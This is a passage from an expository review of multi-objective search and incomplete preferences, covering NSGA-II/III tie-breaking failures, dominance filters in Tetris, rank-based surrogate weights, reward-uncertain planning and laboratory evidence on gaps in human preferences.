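Crowding distance measures how isolated a solution is. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the layer by score, takes the difference between the scores of a solution's two neighbours, and divides it by the range of scores. The crowding distance is the sum of these results over all objectives. Solutions at either end of a sorted list get an infinite distance, so the algorithm discards them last.

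Suppose *N* is 100. If the first layer holds 60 of the 200 solutions and the second holds 70, dominance picks the first 60 survivors and crowding distance picks the other 40 from the second layer. If all 200 are undominated, crowding distance picks every survivor.

### How quickly dominance stops helping

In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) measured the share of solutions that are undominated on NK-landscapes, which are artificial problems with random scores. Each of the 1,024 solutions was a string of ten binary digits, and each objective averaged random contributions from the ten positions. Under 5 per cent of solutions were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven and over 99 per cent with twenty. Seven is close to the ln *n* threshold for a menu of 1,024 options.

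In small populations, nearly all solutions become undominated with fewer objectives. Among ten solutions drawn at random, about 30 per cent were undominated with two objectives, 50 per cent with three, and more than 90 per cent with six. With twelve or more objectives, the share was above 90 per cent at every population size tested.

Progress also slows because improvements become rare. If a random change is equally likely to improve or worsen each objective, independently of the others, the changed solution dominates the original one time in four with two objectives and one time in 1,024 with ten. Improvements become rarer still as the solutions get better. If a change improves each objective only one time in ten, again independently, it improves all ten only one time in ten billion. NSGA-II can still move because it also keeps new solutions that neither dominate the old ones nor are dominated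 by them, but most of its moves are then to solutions of this kind.

Early experiments fit this account. According to Zheng and Doerr's *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022), Khare, Yao and Deb found in 2003 that NSGA-II had more trouble reaching the Pareto front as the number of objectives increased from two to eight. In 2007, Purshouse and Fleming found that the whole population quickly became undominated, and that few new solutions dominated the current ones.

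More recent experiments suggest that dominance can guide a search fairly well if the algorithm never has to discard an undominated solution. In *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, Tang, Liang and Li (2026) compared SEMO, which has no tie-breaker, with NSGA-II and two other established algorithms on four kinds of problem with 100 to 5,000 variables. SEMO mutates a random member of its collection of solutions, adds the result unless an existing member dominates it, and deletes any members the new solution dominates.

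The algorithms were compared by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible objective values their solutions dominate. On a travelling-salesman problem with 100 cities, SEMO reached a hypervolume of 2,180 after 100,000 evaluations, while the best of the others reached 1,950. With 500 cities, SEMO reached 26,300 and fell behind one rival, which reached 27,500. SEMO slowed down more than the others on large problems, but much of the slowdown came from its lack of crossover. Given enough time, it typically found a broader front than its rivals.

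If a search keeps every option that no other option dominates, the collection can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Allmendinger and colleagues tested four ways of storing such a collection and concluded that the time needed to update it is also likely to grow exponentially from about eight objectives onward.

### A benchmark with no dominated solutions

Zheng and Doerr isolated the effect of the tie-breaker with a benchmark called OneMinMax. In its simplest form, a solution is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and the two objectives are to maximize the number of zeros and to maximize the number of ones. Changing a zero to a one raises one score and lowers the other, so no string dominates any other. The algorithm must hold at least one string for each possible combination of scores.

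The version with four objectives splits the string in half and counts zeros and ones separately in each half. With 40 positions, each half can have between 0 and 20 ones, so the front has 21 × 21 = 441 combinations. In general, for an even number *m* of objectives, the front has

*M* = (2*n*/*m* + 1)^(*m*/2)

combinations.

With two objectives, NSGA-II takes on the order of *Nn* log *n* evaluations to cover the front if its population size *N* is at least four times the front's size *M*. Zheng and Doerr proved that it fails with any even number of objectives from four up, and on a version of the problem with three, if the population is at most a fixed multiple of *M*. With probability at least 1 − *T*e^(−*cM*), for some positive constant *c*, a fixed fraction of the front is missing in each of the first *T* rounds. The expected time to cover the front is therefore exponential in *M*, which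 grows like *n*² with three or four objectives.

The failure comes from crowding distance. Solutions with the same score on an objective sit next to one another in that objective's sorted list. All but the first and last of them have neighbours with equal scores, so the objective adds nothing to their crowding distance. With an even number of objectives, at most 4*n* + 2*m* solutions can therefore have a crowding distance above zero, however large the population is.

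For 40 positions and four objectives, that is 168 solutions. If the population is 1,764, four times the size of the front, NSGA-II must discard 1,764 of 3,528 solutions in each round, and at least 3,360 of the 3,528 are tied at zero. It chooses among the tied solutions at random, so each has at least an even chance of being discarded. If three of these tied solutions are the only ones with a certain combination of scores, that combination disappears about one time in seven.

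Crowding distance can also be misleading when no scores are tied. In an example from Zheng and Doerr, a population holds five strings of 400 positions, scored on four objectives. The first string scores (100, 100, 100, 100). The second and third score (99, 101, 0, 200) and (101, 99, 0, 200). The fourth and fifth score (0, 200, 99, 101) and (0, 200, 101, 99).

The first string is far from all the others, but on each objective its neighbours' scores are only one point away. Its crowding distance is 0.08, the lowest of the five, so NSGA-II would discard it first. This can't happen with two objectives, because ranking undominated solutions from best to worst on one objective ranks them from worst to best on the other, so each solution has the same two neighbours in both rankings.

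In experiments with 40 positions and four objectives, Zheng and Doerr ran NSGA-II for 1,000 rounds with populations from 1,764 to 112,896. It never covered the whole front, and much larger populations improved its coverage only slightly. With three objectives and a population of 7,056, the parents and their offspring together covered an average of 291 of the 441 combinations after 1,000 rounds.

GSEMO, a variant of SEMO that can change several positions at once, covered the whole four-objective front in an average of 88,400 evaluations. NSGA-II had failed to cover it after 1.76 million, even with the smallest population. Since no string dominates another on this benchmark, GSEMO succeeded simply by keeping one string for every combination of objective values it found.

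The failure also occurs on problems with dominated solutions. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) extends the result to a benchmark that rewards unbroken runs of ones at the start of a block and of zeros at the end. Many strings in this benchmark are dominated, so sorting by dominance helps, but not enough to make up for the tie-breaker's flaws.

### Changing only the tie-breaker

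NSGA-III, which Deb and Himanshu Jain published in 2014, sorts by dominance in the same way but replaces crowding distance with reference points spread evenly over the space of scores. It assigns each solution to the reference point closest to it in direction, then fills the remaining places from the reference points with the fewest survivors. With enough reference points, solutions with different scores never share one, so each combination of scores on the front keeps at least one solution.

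Wietheger and Doerr (2022), in *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)*, proved that NSGA-III covers the three-objective OneMinMax front in an expected number of rounds of order *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of positions. Opris, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems*, proved the same order for any fixed even number of objectives, with a population proportional to the size of the front. Under their formula, the guarantee requires more than five million reference points for 40 positions and four objectives, although the front has only 441 combinations.

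A smaller change also works. Doerr, Ivan and Krejca (2024, *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule*) kept crowding distance but replaced the random choice among solutions that are still tied. Their version draws as evenly as possible from the different combinations of scores, so that rare ones survive. For an even number of objectives, it covers the OneMinMax front in at most 2e*nM* expected rounds if the population is at least *M* + 4*n* + 2*m*. With 40 positions and four objectives, a population of 609 is enough, and the bound is about 96,000 rounds. Doerr and colleagues didn't try to make the bound tight.

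Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024) instead repaired the crowding distance in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II*. For each objective, they sort solutions from best to worst and measure how far each one is from the nearest solution above it, counting differences on all objectives. In the example with five strings, the isolated string's distance rises from 0.08 to 8. On OneMinMax and three other benchmarks, the repaired algorithm matches the proven speed of NSGA-III, up to a constant factor.

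These results isolate the effect of tie-breaking unusually well. The algorithms all use the same dominance relation, which on OneMinMax leaves every pair of different score combinations unranked. Whether an algorithm covers the front in polynomial or exponential time therefore depends entirely on how it handles ties.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The tie-breaker also matters with only two objectives. Opris (2025), in *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III*, proved that when the population is slightly larger than the front, NSGA-III covers the two-objective OneMinMax front faster than NSGA-II by a factor of about *N*/*n*.

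A population may also be too small to cover the front, in which case the aim is to avoid large gaps. Deng, Zheng and Doerr (2025), in *The First Theoretical Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III*, studied this for OneMinMax with two objectives. If NSGA-III has at least as many solutions as reference points, its longest gap is at most about 2.2 times the gap under perfectly even spacing, which depends on the number of reference points. Adding solutions without adding reference points doesn't improve this guarantee.

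In *SPEA2+*, Dang, Opris and Sudholt (2026) found that another popular algorithm, SPEA2, can take exponential time on a problem with only two objectives. Their benchmark changes OneMinMax so that the all-ones and all-zeros strings dominate every other string. After finding all-ones, the algorithm still has to reach all-zeros through a population of dominated strings, none of which dominates another.

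SPEA2 chooses among these by the distance to the *k*th nearest neighbour, where *k* depends on the population size. If mutation produces *k* new strings close to a promising one, the whole cluster looks crowded, and the algorithm can delete all of it at once. For any fixed population size, the expected time to find both strings is therefore exponential. Comparing all the distances instead of only the *k*th makes the time polynomial. In experiments with 80 positions, populations of up to 25 and a budget of 512,000 evaluations, SPEA2 found both strings in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, while the corrected version and three other algorithms found both in every run.

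Keeping every undominated solution doesn't always solve the problem either. Dang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that GSEMO, which relies on dominance alone, can be exponentially slower than NSGA-II.

A good tie-breaker also doesn't shrink a large front. Opris (2026), in *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization*, analysed NSGA-III on a harder version of OneMinMax, in which the algorithm must change several positions at once to reach some parts of the front. If that number of positions is fixed, the bound on the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of objectives, but it requires a population of at least 2(2*n*/*m* + 1)^(*m*/2), where *n* is the number of positions and *m* the number of objectives. For 40 positions, that is 882 solutions with four objectives, about 29,000 with eight and 19.5 million with twenty.

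Opris also proved that crossover can speed up this search, sometimes exponentially, for any even number of objectives. Allmendinger and colleagues had doubts about crossover, because with more than 13 objectives the undominated strings in their experiments were as different as random strings. Combining two such strings may preserve little of what made either one good. The results are compatible, because Opris's benchmark consists of separate blocks that crossover can recombine.

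### When extra objectives do little harm

Counting undominated solutions can exaggerate how hard a problem is to search. Schütze, Lara and Coello Coello (2011), in *On the influence of the number of objectives on the hardness*, propose looking instead at how likely a population is to improve, which depends on how many directions of change improve every objective. For continuous problems in which each objective has a single peak, they conjectured that an extra objective makes the problem harder, but not by enough to matter in practice, and their experiments supported this.

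A random step can often improve many objectives at once if the objectives are closely aligned. Suppose a walker wants to get closer to a hundred towns, all within 1 km of a central point that is 10 km away. Half of all directions bring the walker closer to any given town, and at least 47 per cent bring the walker closer to all hundred. If the objectives were independent, the chance that a random direction improved all of them would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

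The walker can use dominance to choose each step until reaching the area between the towns, where every step leads away from at least one of them. Every spot there is undominated, but any two are at most 2 km apart, so an arbitrary pick can add at most 2 km to the distance from any town.

Practical problems may lie between this case and independent objectives. *Identifying Properties of Real-World Optimisation Problems through a Questionnaire* (2020) reports correlated objectives in 53 per cent of the problems with more than one objective. The figure was 50 per cent for problems with many objectives, but only eight of the 45 responses described such problems. In 44 per cent of the problems with more than one objective, some objectives mattered more than others, and an algorithm can use that information in addition to dominance.

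### Covering the front or finding one good option

As Zheng, Gao and Doerr explain, these algorithms try to cover the whole front so that a person can choose from it using preferences that the problem leaves out. An agent acting for itself usually needs only one good option, which can be far easier to find. On OneMinMax, every string is undominated, so such an agent would succeed with its first guess. On the benchmark where SPEA2 fails, the algorithm has trouble only after finding one of the two undominated strings. The exponential bounds are therefore not evidence that an agent with incomplete preferences would need exponential time to find an acceptable option.

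But an agent does have to decide where to search. If it can compare options only by dominance and most of them are undominated, its tie-breaker determines which ones it explores next. The tie-breakers in these algorithms favour variety. That helps them cover the Pareto front, but it doesn't move the search towards what a particular user would want, which a single ranking of all the options can do.

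*Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with the IMAP-IGS Preference-Guided Metaheuristic Framework* (2026) compares the two approaches directly. Its algorithm combines the preferences of several stakeholders into one score and searches for the solution with the highest score. It ran unchanged on problems with five, eight and ten objectives. Given the same number of evaluations, NSGA-III and two other algorithms built for many objectives returned sparse fronts. Choosing the best solution from those fronts afterwards narrowed the gap but did not close it, because the fronts often contained no solution near the optimum.

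The comparison favours the algorithm that optimises the score from the start, but an agent with gaps in its preferences faces the same disadvantage if it fills them only after searching. It may have missed the options that its final ranking would put first.

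## Tasks in which a partial ranking is nearly enough

Search by dominance alone breaks down when many independent objectives conflict. But in several tasks that researchers have measured, an agent makes nearly the same choices as one that has settled every trade-off, even though it knows only which features of an option are good and which are bad, not how much of one is worth giving up for another.

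### Placing pieces in Tetris

In Tetris, pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time into a grid. The player chooses where each piece lands, full rows disappear, and the game ends when there is no room for the next piece. Strong programs score each possible placement by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of holes buried under filled cells.

*Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal, 2016) examines how much of this scoring function a player needs to know. It starts from BCTS, a strong program that uses eight features. A player who knows only whether each feature is good or bad can still rule out any placement that another one dominates. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) reports that this cut the median number of placements from 17 to 3. A stricter filter, cumulative dominance, also uses the order of the features' weights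 and cut the median to 1, so the signs and order of the weights settled at least half of all decisions. Neither filter removes the placement that BCTS scores highest, so any loss comes from the choice among the remaining placements.

If the eight features had ranked the 17 placements independently, about 16 would have been undominated, by the recurrence for independent criteria. Only three were, which is close to the number that two independent criteria would leave. The features overlap heavily because a piece that covers an empty cell adds a hole and usually worsens several other features.

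A player can also do well with very rough weights. Pierre Dellacherie, who claimed to be only an average Tetris player, picked six features and tuned their weights by trial and error. Holes counted four times as much as each of the other five features. The program cleared 660,000 rows in an average game. Later programs added two features, had their weights tuned by automated search, and cleared about 35 million rows. One of them ended up with weights very close to Dellacherie's.

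That fifty-fold difference in score overstates how much better the later programs chose. Clearing a row of ten cells takes two and a half pieces, so Dellacherie's program survived about 1.7 million placements and the later ones about 88 million. All of them almost always chose safely. Dellacherie's program also played under a stricter rule for when the game ends.

Knowing the signs speeds up learning too. In *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019) gave an agent the sign of each feature and let it use both dominance filters on a smaller board. Before each move, the agent simulated seven short continuations of every placement and chose the placement that did best. It then fitted weights to its choices so far, with a penalty that pulled the weights towards one another. After three choices it cleared more than 1,000 rows on average,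 and after a hundred it cleared 4,800.

In a companion paper, *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the same researchers had the agent learn the signs itself. It ignored every feature at first. It gave a feature a weight of plus or minus one once its chosen placements had scored higher or lower on that feature than the alternatives significantly more often than chance. In one run it had all eight signs after about 36 decisions, and only then began to refine the weights. It soon played almost as well as an agent that knew the signs from the start. Agents that learned signs and sizes together were still far behind after 400 decisions.

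The main doubt about these results concerns the features. In the published reviews from ICML, the machine-learning conference where *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* appeared, one referee worried that the paper shows only that decisions are easy once someone has engineered good features. Another asked whether random weights and features would show the same pattern. For simple dominance they wouldn't, since independent features would leave 16 of 17 placements in contention. The first worry is harder to answer. An early program that used only the number of holes and the height of the tallest column cleared about 30 rows, and researchers needed more than a decade to reach the features that BCTS uses. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to find its own features, and if they were poor, dominance could eliminate the best move. The option space is also small, since Tetris never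 offers more than 34 placements at once.

### When the order of the criteria is known

*Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) explains cumulative dominance with two piles of coins. The first has six one-dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and the second has three, five and one of these, respectively. Neither pile dominates, because the second has more fifty-cent coins and the first has more of the other two. But the first has more dollar coins (6 against 3), more coins worth at least fifty cents (10 against 8) and more coins altogether (12 against 9). We can therefore tell that the first pile is worth more by knowing only the order of the coins' values.

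In general, one option cumulatively dominates another if, as scores are added from the most important criterion to the least, its running total is never lower than the other's and is higher at least once. The graduate who knew only that early income mattered at least as much as later income was using this test. With ten independent criteria on the same scale, cumulative dominance ranks 35 per cent of pairs, while simple dominance ranks about 0.2 per cent. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, had earlier studied the idea for attributes that an option either has or lacks.

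Şimşek measured how often such shortcuts work on 51 real data sets from fields including ecology, medicine and sport. Each data set had 12 to 601 objects with 3 to 21 attributes, and the task was to pick which of two objects had the higher value on an unobserved quantity, such as the future return on a house. Şimşek judged the shortcuts against a linear rule, a weighted sum of the attributes fitted to other objects in the same data set. Şimşek also repeated the analysis after splitting every numerical attribute into high and low.

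The table gives averages over the data sets. In the first two rows, a pair counts as settled if one object dominates or the two are equivalent, and the agent guesses on all other pairs. In the last row, the agent looks only at the most important attribute on which the objects differ, and a pair counts as settled if that attribute gives the same answer as the linear rule.

| What the agent uses | Pairs settled, original data | Accuracy as a share of the linear rule's | Pairs settled, high/low data | Accuracy as a share of the linear rule's |
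|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of the weights | 25% | 77% | 51% | 87% |
| Signs and order | 58% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| One attribute | 83% | 94% | 93% | 98% |

Raw accuracy overstates how well the shortcuts perform, because guessing alone is right about half the time. On the original data, the linear rule was right for 79 per cent of pairs. The signs alone achieved only a little over a third of the linear rule's improvement over guessing. Adding the order raised this to about three quarters, and the single attribute achieved about four fifths. Knowing the order of the criteria as well as their signs is evidently worth much more than knowing the signs alone.

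One attribute does so well because the weights are unequal. If the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, each exceeds all the later ones combined, so when each attribute is simply high or low, the first one on which two options differ always decides between them. Only 17 per cent of Şimşek's fitted rules had weights that fell this steeply, but milder inequality is usually enough. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the second and third attributes can outweigh the first only if both favour the other option.

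An agent can settle more pairs by accepting a small risk of error. Suppose five attributes favour one house and one favours the other, and each attribute's contribution is equally likely to be any value from zero to the same maximum. The single attribute then outweighs the other five combined in one case in 720. Şimşek counted a pair as settled if the estimated probability that the linear rule would favour the chosen option was at least 99 per cent. This raised the share of settled pairs from 25 to 35 per cent for simple dominance and from 58 to 74 per cent for cumulative dominance. With more than two options, however, five-to-one majorities can produce cycles, as the four-out-of-five rule did.

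All of these figures are for pairs, so they don't show how many options would remain undecided on a long menu. The results also vary widely around the averages. On the original data, simple dominance settled 91 per cent of pairs in one data set and almost none in another. Somebody had also already chosen the attributes because they seemed relevant to one definite question, and in an open-ended environment, choosing the attributes is a large part of the work.

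### Turning an order into weights

If cumulative dominance leaves several options, an agent can make up weights that fit the order and pick the option with the highest total. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared three formulas for doing this. All three were surprisingly good at finding the best option, and the most accurate was the rank-order centroid. This is the average of all the weightings that fit the order. With *d* criteria, it gives the criterion in place *i* a weight of

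(1/*i* + 1/(*i* + 1) + … + 1/*d*)/*d*.

For three criteria, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

Such an agent loses little in a simple model. Suppose scores on the criteria are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and every weighting that fits the order is equally likely to be the true one. If the agent's totals have correlation *r* with the true totals, its pick's average advantage over a random option is *r* times the best option's, however many options there are. For centroid weights, *r* averages 97 to 98 per cent, whether there are three criteria or ten. For equal weights, which use only the signs, it averages 83 per cent with three criteria and 76 per cent with ten.

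At a correlation of 0.97, the made-up weights and the true ones lead to the same choice in 92 per cent of pairs. They do so less often on longer menus, and the chance tends to zero as the menu grows. The agent still keeps 97 per cent of the possible gain, because when it misses the best option it usually chooses one almost as good. The optimum is flat, meaning that moderate errors in the weights reduce the gain only slightly.

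*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* later tested eight methods against weights that real decision-makers had given. A method called sum reciprocal came closest on average, ahead of the rank-order centroid. A rule that makes each weight 0.716 times the one before it did as well as sum reciprocal on three of the four measures. With five criteria, that rule gives weights from 0.35 down to 0.09, whereas centroid weights run from 0.46 to 0.04. This difference hardly matters in the model above, where an agent using centroid weights would still keep 98 per cent of the possible gain if the flatter weights were the true ones.

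Equal weights can even predict better than fitted ones. In their first 2019 paper, Lichtenberg and Şimşek predicted the rents of 2,053 flats from ten features, after guessing whether each would raise or lower the rent. They expected warm water, for instance, to raise it. A model that weighted all the features equally predicted rents better than models that estimated each weight separately, however much data those models had. Each estimated weight adds a source of error, and on these data the errors reduced accuracy more than fitting the weights improved it.

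Errors in the weights matter much more when criteria conflict. Suppose two criteria have true weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and the agent uses centroid weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The agent keeps 93 per cent of the possible gain if the criteria are independent, but only 75 per cent if their correlation is −0.9, as it might be for low price and closeness to the beach when choosing a hotel.

The model also assumes that the agent has a full list of criteria. If the true weights were the centroid ones, an agent that overlooked the most important of three criteria would keep only 44 per cent of the gain, even if it knew the exact weights of the other two. In an unfamiliar environment, overlooking a criterion may therefore be a greater danger than leaving the trade-offs unsettled.

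### Planning when the reward is partly known

The same question arises for whole plans. In a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning, an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each and collects rewards. A policy specifies an action for every state. Designers often find it hard to say exactly what each reward should be, so *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) gives the planner only a range for each. The paper counts a policy as undominated if it is best for at least one reward function within the ranges. E-admissibility applies the same test to beliefs.

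The test problems were random, and the reward depended on a few yes-or-no attributes of the state. With 64 states, there were on average 2 undominated policies when one attribute affected the reward, 10 with two attributes, 760 with three and about 6,100 with four. The number of states mattered much less. With two attributes, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average only from 3.5 to 11.

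In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) found that the number of undominated policies grew faster with the number of states. When three numbers determined the reward, the largest counts rose from about 140 with eight states to about 2,000 with 32. With four numbers and 32 states, some problems had tens of thousands. That is still a tiny share of the total, since five actions in each of 32 states allow more than 10²² policies.

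Regan and Boutilier used minimax regret to choose among the undominated policies. A policy's regret under a given reward function is how much worse it is than the best policy for that function. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

For the family choosing an outing, the picnic was worth 8 at the lowest chance of rain and 2 at the highest, the museum 2 and 8, and the cinema 4 at both. The family could regret the picnic or the museum by as much as 6, because the other might have been worth 8 when the chosen outing was worth 2, but it could regret the cinema by at most 4. Minimax regret therefore picks the cinema, which E-admissibility had ruled out. Tossing a coin between the picnic and the museum is better still, with a largest regret of 3. When any of the completions might be the right one, minimax regret makes the largest possible loss from incomplete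 preferences as small as it can be.

Finding this policy is computationally hard in general, but a small sample of the undominated policies gives a close approximation. In problems with three reward attributes, Regan and Boutilier needed about 300 policies for 128 states and 500 for 256 states to estimate the minimax regret to within 2 per cent. Many undominated policies must therefore be almost interchangeable. In a follow-up, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they found that for any reward function in the range, the best of 500 well-chosen policies fell short of the true optimum by less than 1 per cent of the initial error bound.

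If the reward ranges are wide, even a policy that gets close to the minimax regret may be much worse than the best policy for the true reward, and only more information about the reward can change that. The follow-up tested this on a model of a system that helps people with dementia through everyday tasks such as handwashing. The system can wait, give a more or less intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. The caregiver has to judge how bad each prompt is compared with a delay. The planner asked simulated questions about whether a particular reward exceeded a given value, and kept fewer than 5 per cent of the undominated policies in memory.

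After each answer, the planner dropped policies that had become dominated and added new ones. It cut the upper bound on its regret to 20 per cent of the starting level after about 12 questions and found the optimal policy after about 60. A planner that never updated its set needed almost 35 questions to reach 20 per cent and then got stuck at about 18 per cent, so the small set was good enough only because the first planner kept revising it.

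These experiments used a fixed list of reward attributes, and the largest random problems had 256 states. An agent in an open-ended environment may keep discovering new things to care about, each of which would add an attribute, and going from three attributes to four multiplied the number of undominated policies by eight. The dementia example also assumes that the caregiver can answer every question. If the gaps in the caregiver's preferences are what Sen calls assertive, meaning they remain after all reasoning is done, the questions have no answers and asking them doesn't reduce the regret.

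## Gaps measured in human choice

People choose homes, jobs and savings plans from very large sets of options, usually without settling every trade-off. If their preferences have many deep gaps, such gaps are compatible with competent choice. Economists have tried to measure these gaps in the laboratory, mostly with small gambles and consumer goods.

Experimenters can't detect a gap in preferences from a single choice, so they look for behaviour that complete preferences wouldn't produce. The usual signs are paying to defer a choice, choosing to randomise, keeping the status quo, and failing the small-improvement test.

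### Other causes of the same behaviour

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither, although he would have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, gives three reasons why people put off choosing: they can't compare the options, they find none of them good enough, or there are too many to think through. Schelling's case looks like a gap in his preferences, because either encyclopedia was good enough and two are not too many to think through.

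Keeping the status quo is harder to interpret. Gerasimou contrasts someone who keeps an existing insurance policy with someone who has no policy and doesn't buy one. The first may prefer the policy they have. The second has put off choosing, even if any policy would be better than none.

People who randomise may have a gap, but they may also be indifferent or enjoy leaving things to chance. The small-improvement test can also mislead. Someone who slightly prefers one option will sometimes pick the other by mistake, and a tiny improvement to either will hardly change how often this happens. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence of a gap unless the person would nearly always choose the improved option over the original.

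### Keeping options open and tossing coins

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test that Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer designed in 2006. Participants could commit to either a gamble or a sum of money and receive a small bonus, or give up the bonus and choose between the two a week later. Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpreted giving up the bonus as a sign of a gap in preferences.

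They measured a gap's width as the range of sums that a person can't rank against the gamble, divided by the difference between the gamble's two prizes. On this measure, the earlier $13 gap around a 50 per cent chance of $100 is 13 per cent wide. But a person with complete preferences might also pay to wait if they thought their preferences could change during the week.

Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, had participants choose between a bet with an unknown chance of winning and a lottery with a known chance and the same prizes. The known chance varied from question to question, and participants could also let a random device choose for them. As the known chance rises, someone with complete preferences should switch from the bet to the lottery once and be indifferent only at that point, if at all. About half of the participants chose the random device more than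 once.

Repeated randomising rules out complete preferences only if those preferences satisfy certainty independence, the independence axiom restricted to mixing with a sure thing. A follow-up experiment offered the random device at a small price. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of those who repeatedly randomised never paid for it, as expected of people with gaps in their preferences, while about a third always paid and so seemed to want the randomness itself. If these shares hold generally, the method finds gaps in about a quarter of people.

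Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2021) let participants set the probability of receiving each of two options, in steps of ten percentage points. Many chose to randomise for wide ranges of sure payments. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that incomplete preferences could explain this, but so could complete preferences that violate the independence axiom. The ranges may therefore be wider than any gaps in the participants' preferences.

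### Choosing headsets with and without a way out

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested what happens when people have to choose. At the University of St Andrews, 282 participants saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets that can be made from a set of five. One group of 128 had to choose from every menu. The other 154 could put off a choice for £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6, and one participant in four won a headset.

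About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred on almost half of their menus. Among people who had to choose, 57 per cent made choices that fitted a single ranking of the headsets, compared with 71 per cent of those who could defer.

Part of this difference arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Random choices would almost never fit a ranking across all 26 menus, but would fit one about 10 per cent of the time on the menus where members of the second group chose. Subtracting these chance rates leaves 57 per cent for the first group and 61 per cent for the second, a much smaller advantage for letting people defer.

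A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that gaps cause inconsistency. When everyone had to choose, 70 per cent of the most decisive third of participants were consistent, compared with 47 per cent of the least decisive third. Among those who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice also fell by about 5 per cent with each menu. Some of their gaps were probably what Sen calls tentative, and closed after they had thought longer about the headsets.

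For about 80 per cent of the people who deferred, the best explanation was a rule under which a person chooses only if they prefer one option to all the others. Under this rule, a person cannot choose when a gap in their preferences affects the choice, whereas an agent that follows maximality and is willing to pick arbitrarily still can. Complete preferences better explained the behaviour of the remaining people who deferred.

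Paying to defer is still an unreliable sign of a gap. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred on at least one menu that contained only one headset, about four in ten of those who had understood the instructions and were allowed to defer. They can't have deferred there because they were struggling to compare headsets, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these people out of the main analysis.

### Asking people what they can't rank

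Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people report gaps in their preferences directly. The 639 participants in the main sample compared gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, such as one that paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or say that they didn't know. An algorithm learned from their rankings, ignoring every "don't know", and then chose a gamble for them. Participants therefore had a reason to say "don't know" when a ranking might lead to a worse choice.

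In this experiment, 39 per cent of people reported at least one gap, but gaps made up only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. People who reported any gaps had 3.3 on average, and the most anyone reported was 17. Nielsen and Rigotti chose many of the gambles because they expected people to find them hard to compare, so randomly chosen pairs might have produced fewer gaps. But when they made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people reporting a gap rose to 76 per cent.

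Imprecise beliefs explained little of this. Of the participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent reported a gap, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. Gaps were about as common when Nielsen and Rigotti told people the exact probability. People seemed to have gaps mainly because they didn't know how much risk they were willing to take.

The same participants made every comparison again without the option of saying "don't know". Ninety-five per cent of them reversed at least one strict preference they had stated in the other version. Nielsen and Rigotti treat these reversals as indirect evidence of gaps, which would mean nearly everyone has some.

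That conclusion is too strong, because occasional mistakes could produce the same figure. If each of 50 comparisons had a 6 per cent chance of being reversed by accident, about 95 per cent of people would make at least one reversal. Reversals were most common in the comparisons where other people reported gaps, which suggests that they weren't all careless slips. But people also make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value, so people with complete preferences could still produce this pattern.

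### Undominated portfolios

Gaps in preferences matter more for choice if they leave many options undominated. Karni and Vierø study how incompleteness affects the set of undominated options in a model of an investor with two securities, one that pays a dollar if an event happens and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. They prove that if one investor's beliefs and risk attitudes are both more incomplete than another's, by their comparison, then every portfolio that is undominated for the second investor is also undominated for the first, and other portfolios may be too.

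Suppose an investor has 50 units of each security, can exchange them one for one, and has logarithmic utility, a standard model of risk aversion. If the investor assigns the event a probability *p*, they should hold 100*p* units of the first security.

| Range of probabilities | Undominated holdings of the first security | Share of all whole-number portfolios | Largest loss, as a share of wealth |
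|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 50 | 1% | 0 |
| 40–60% | 40 to 60 | 21% | 8% |
| 30–70% | 30 to 70 | 41% | 29% |

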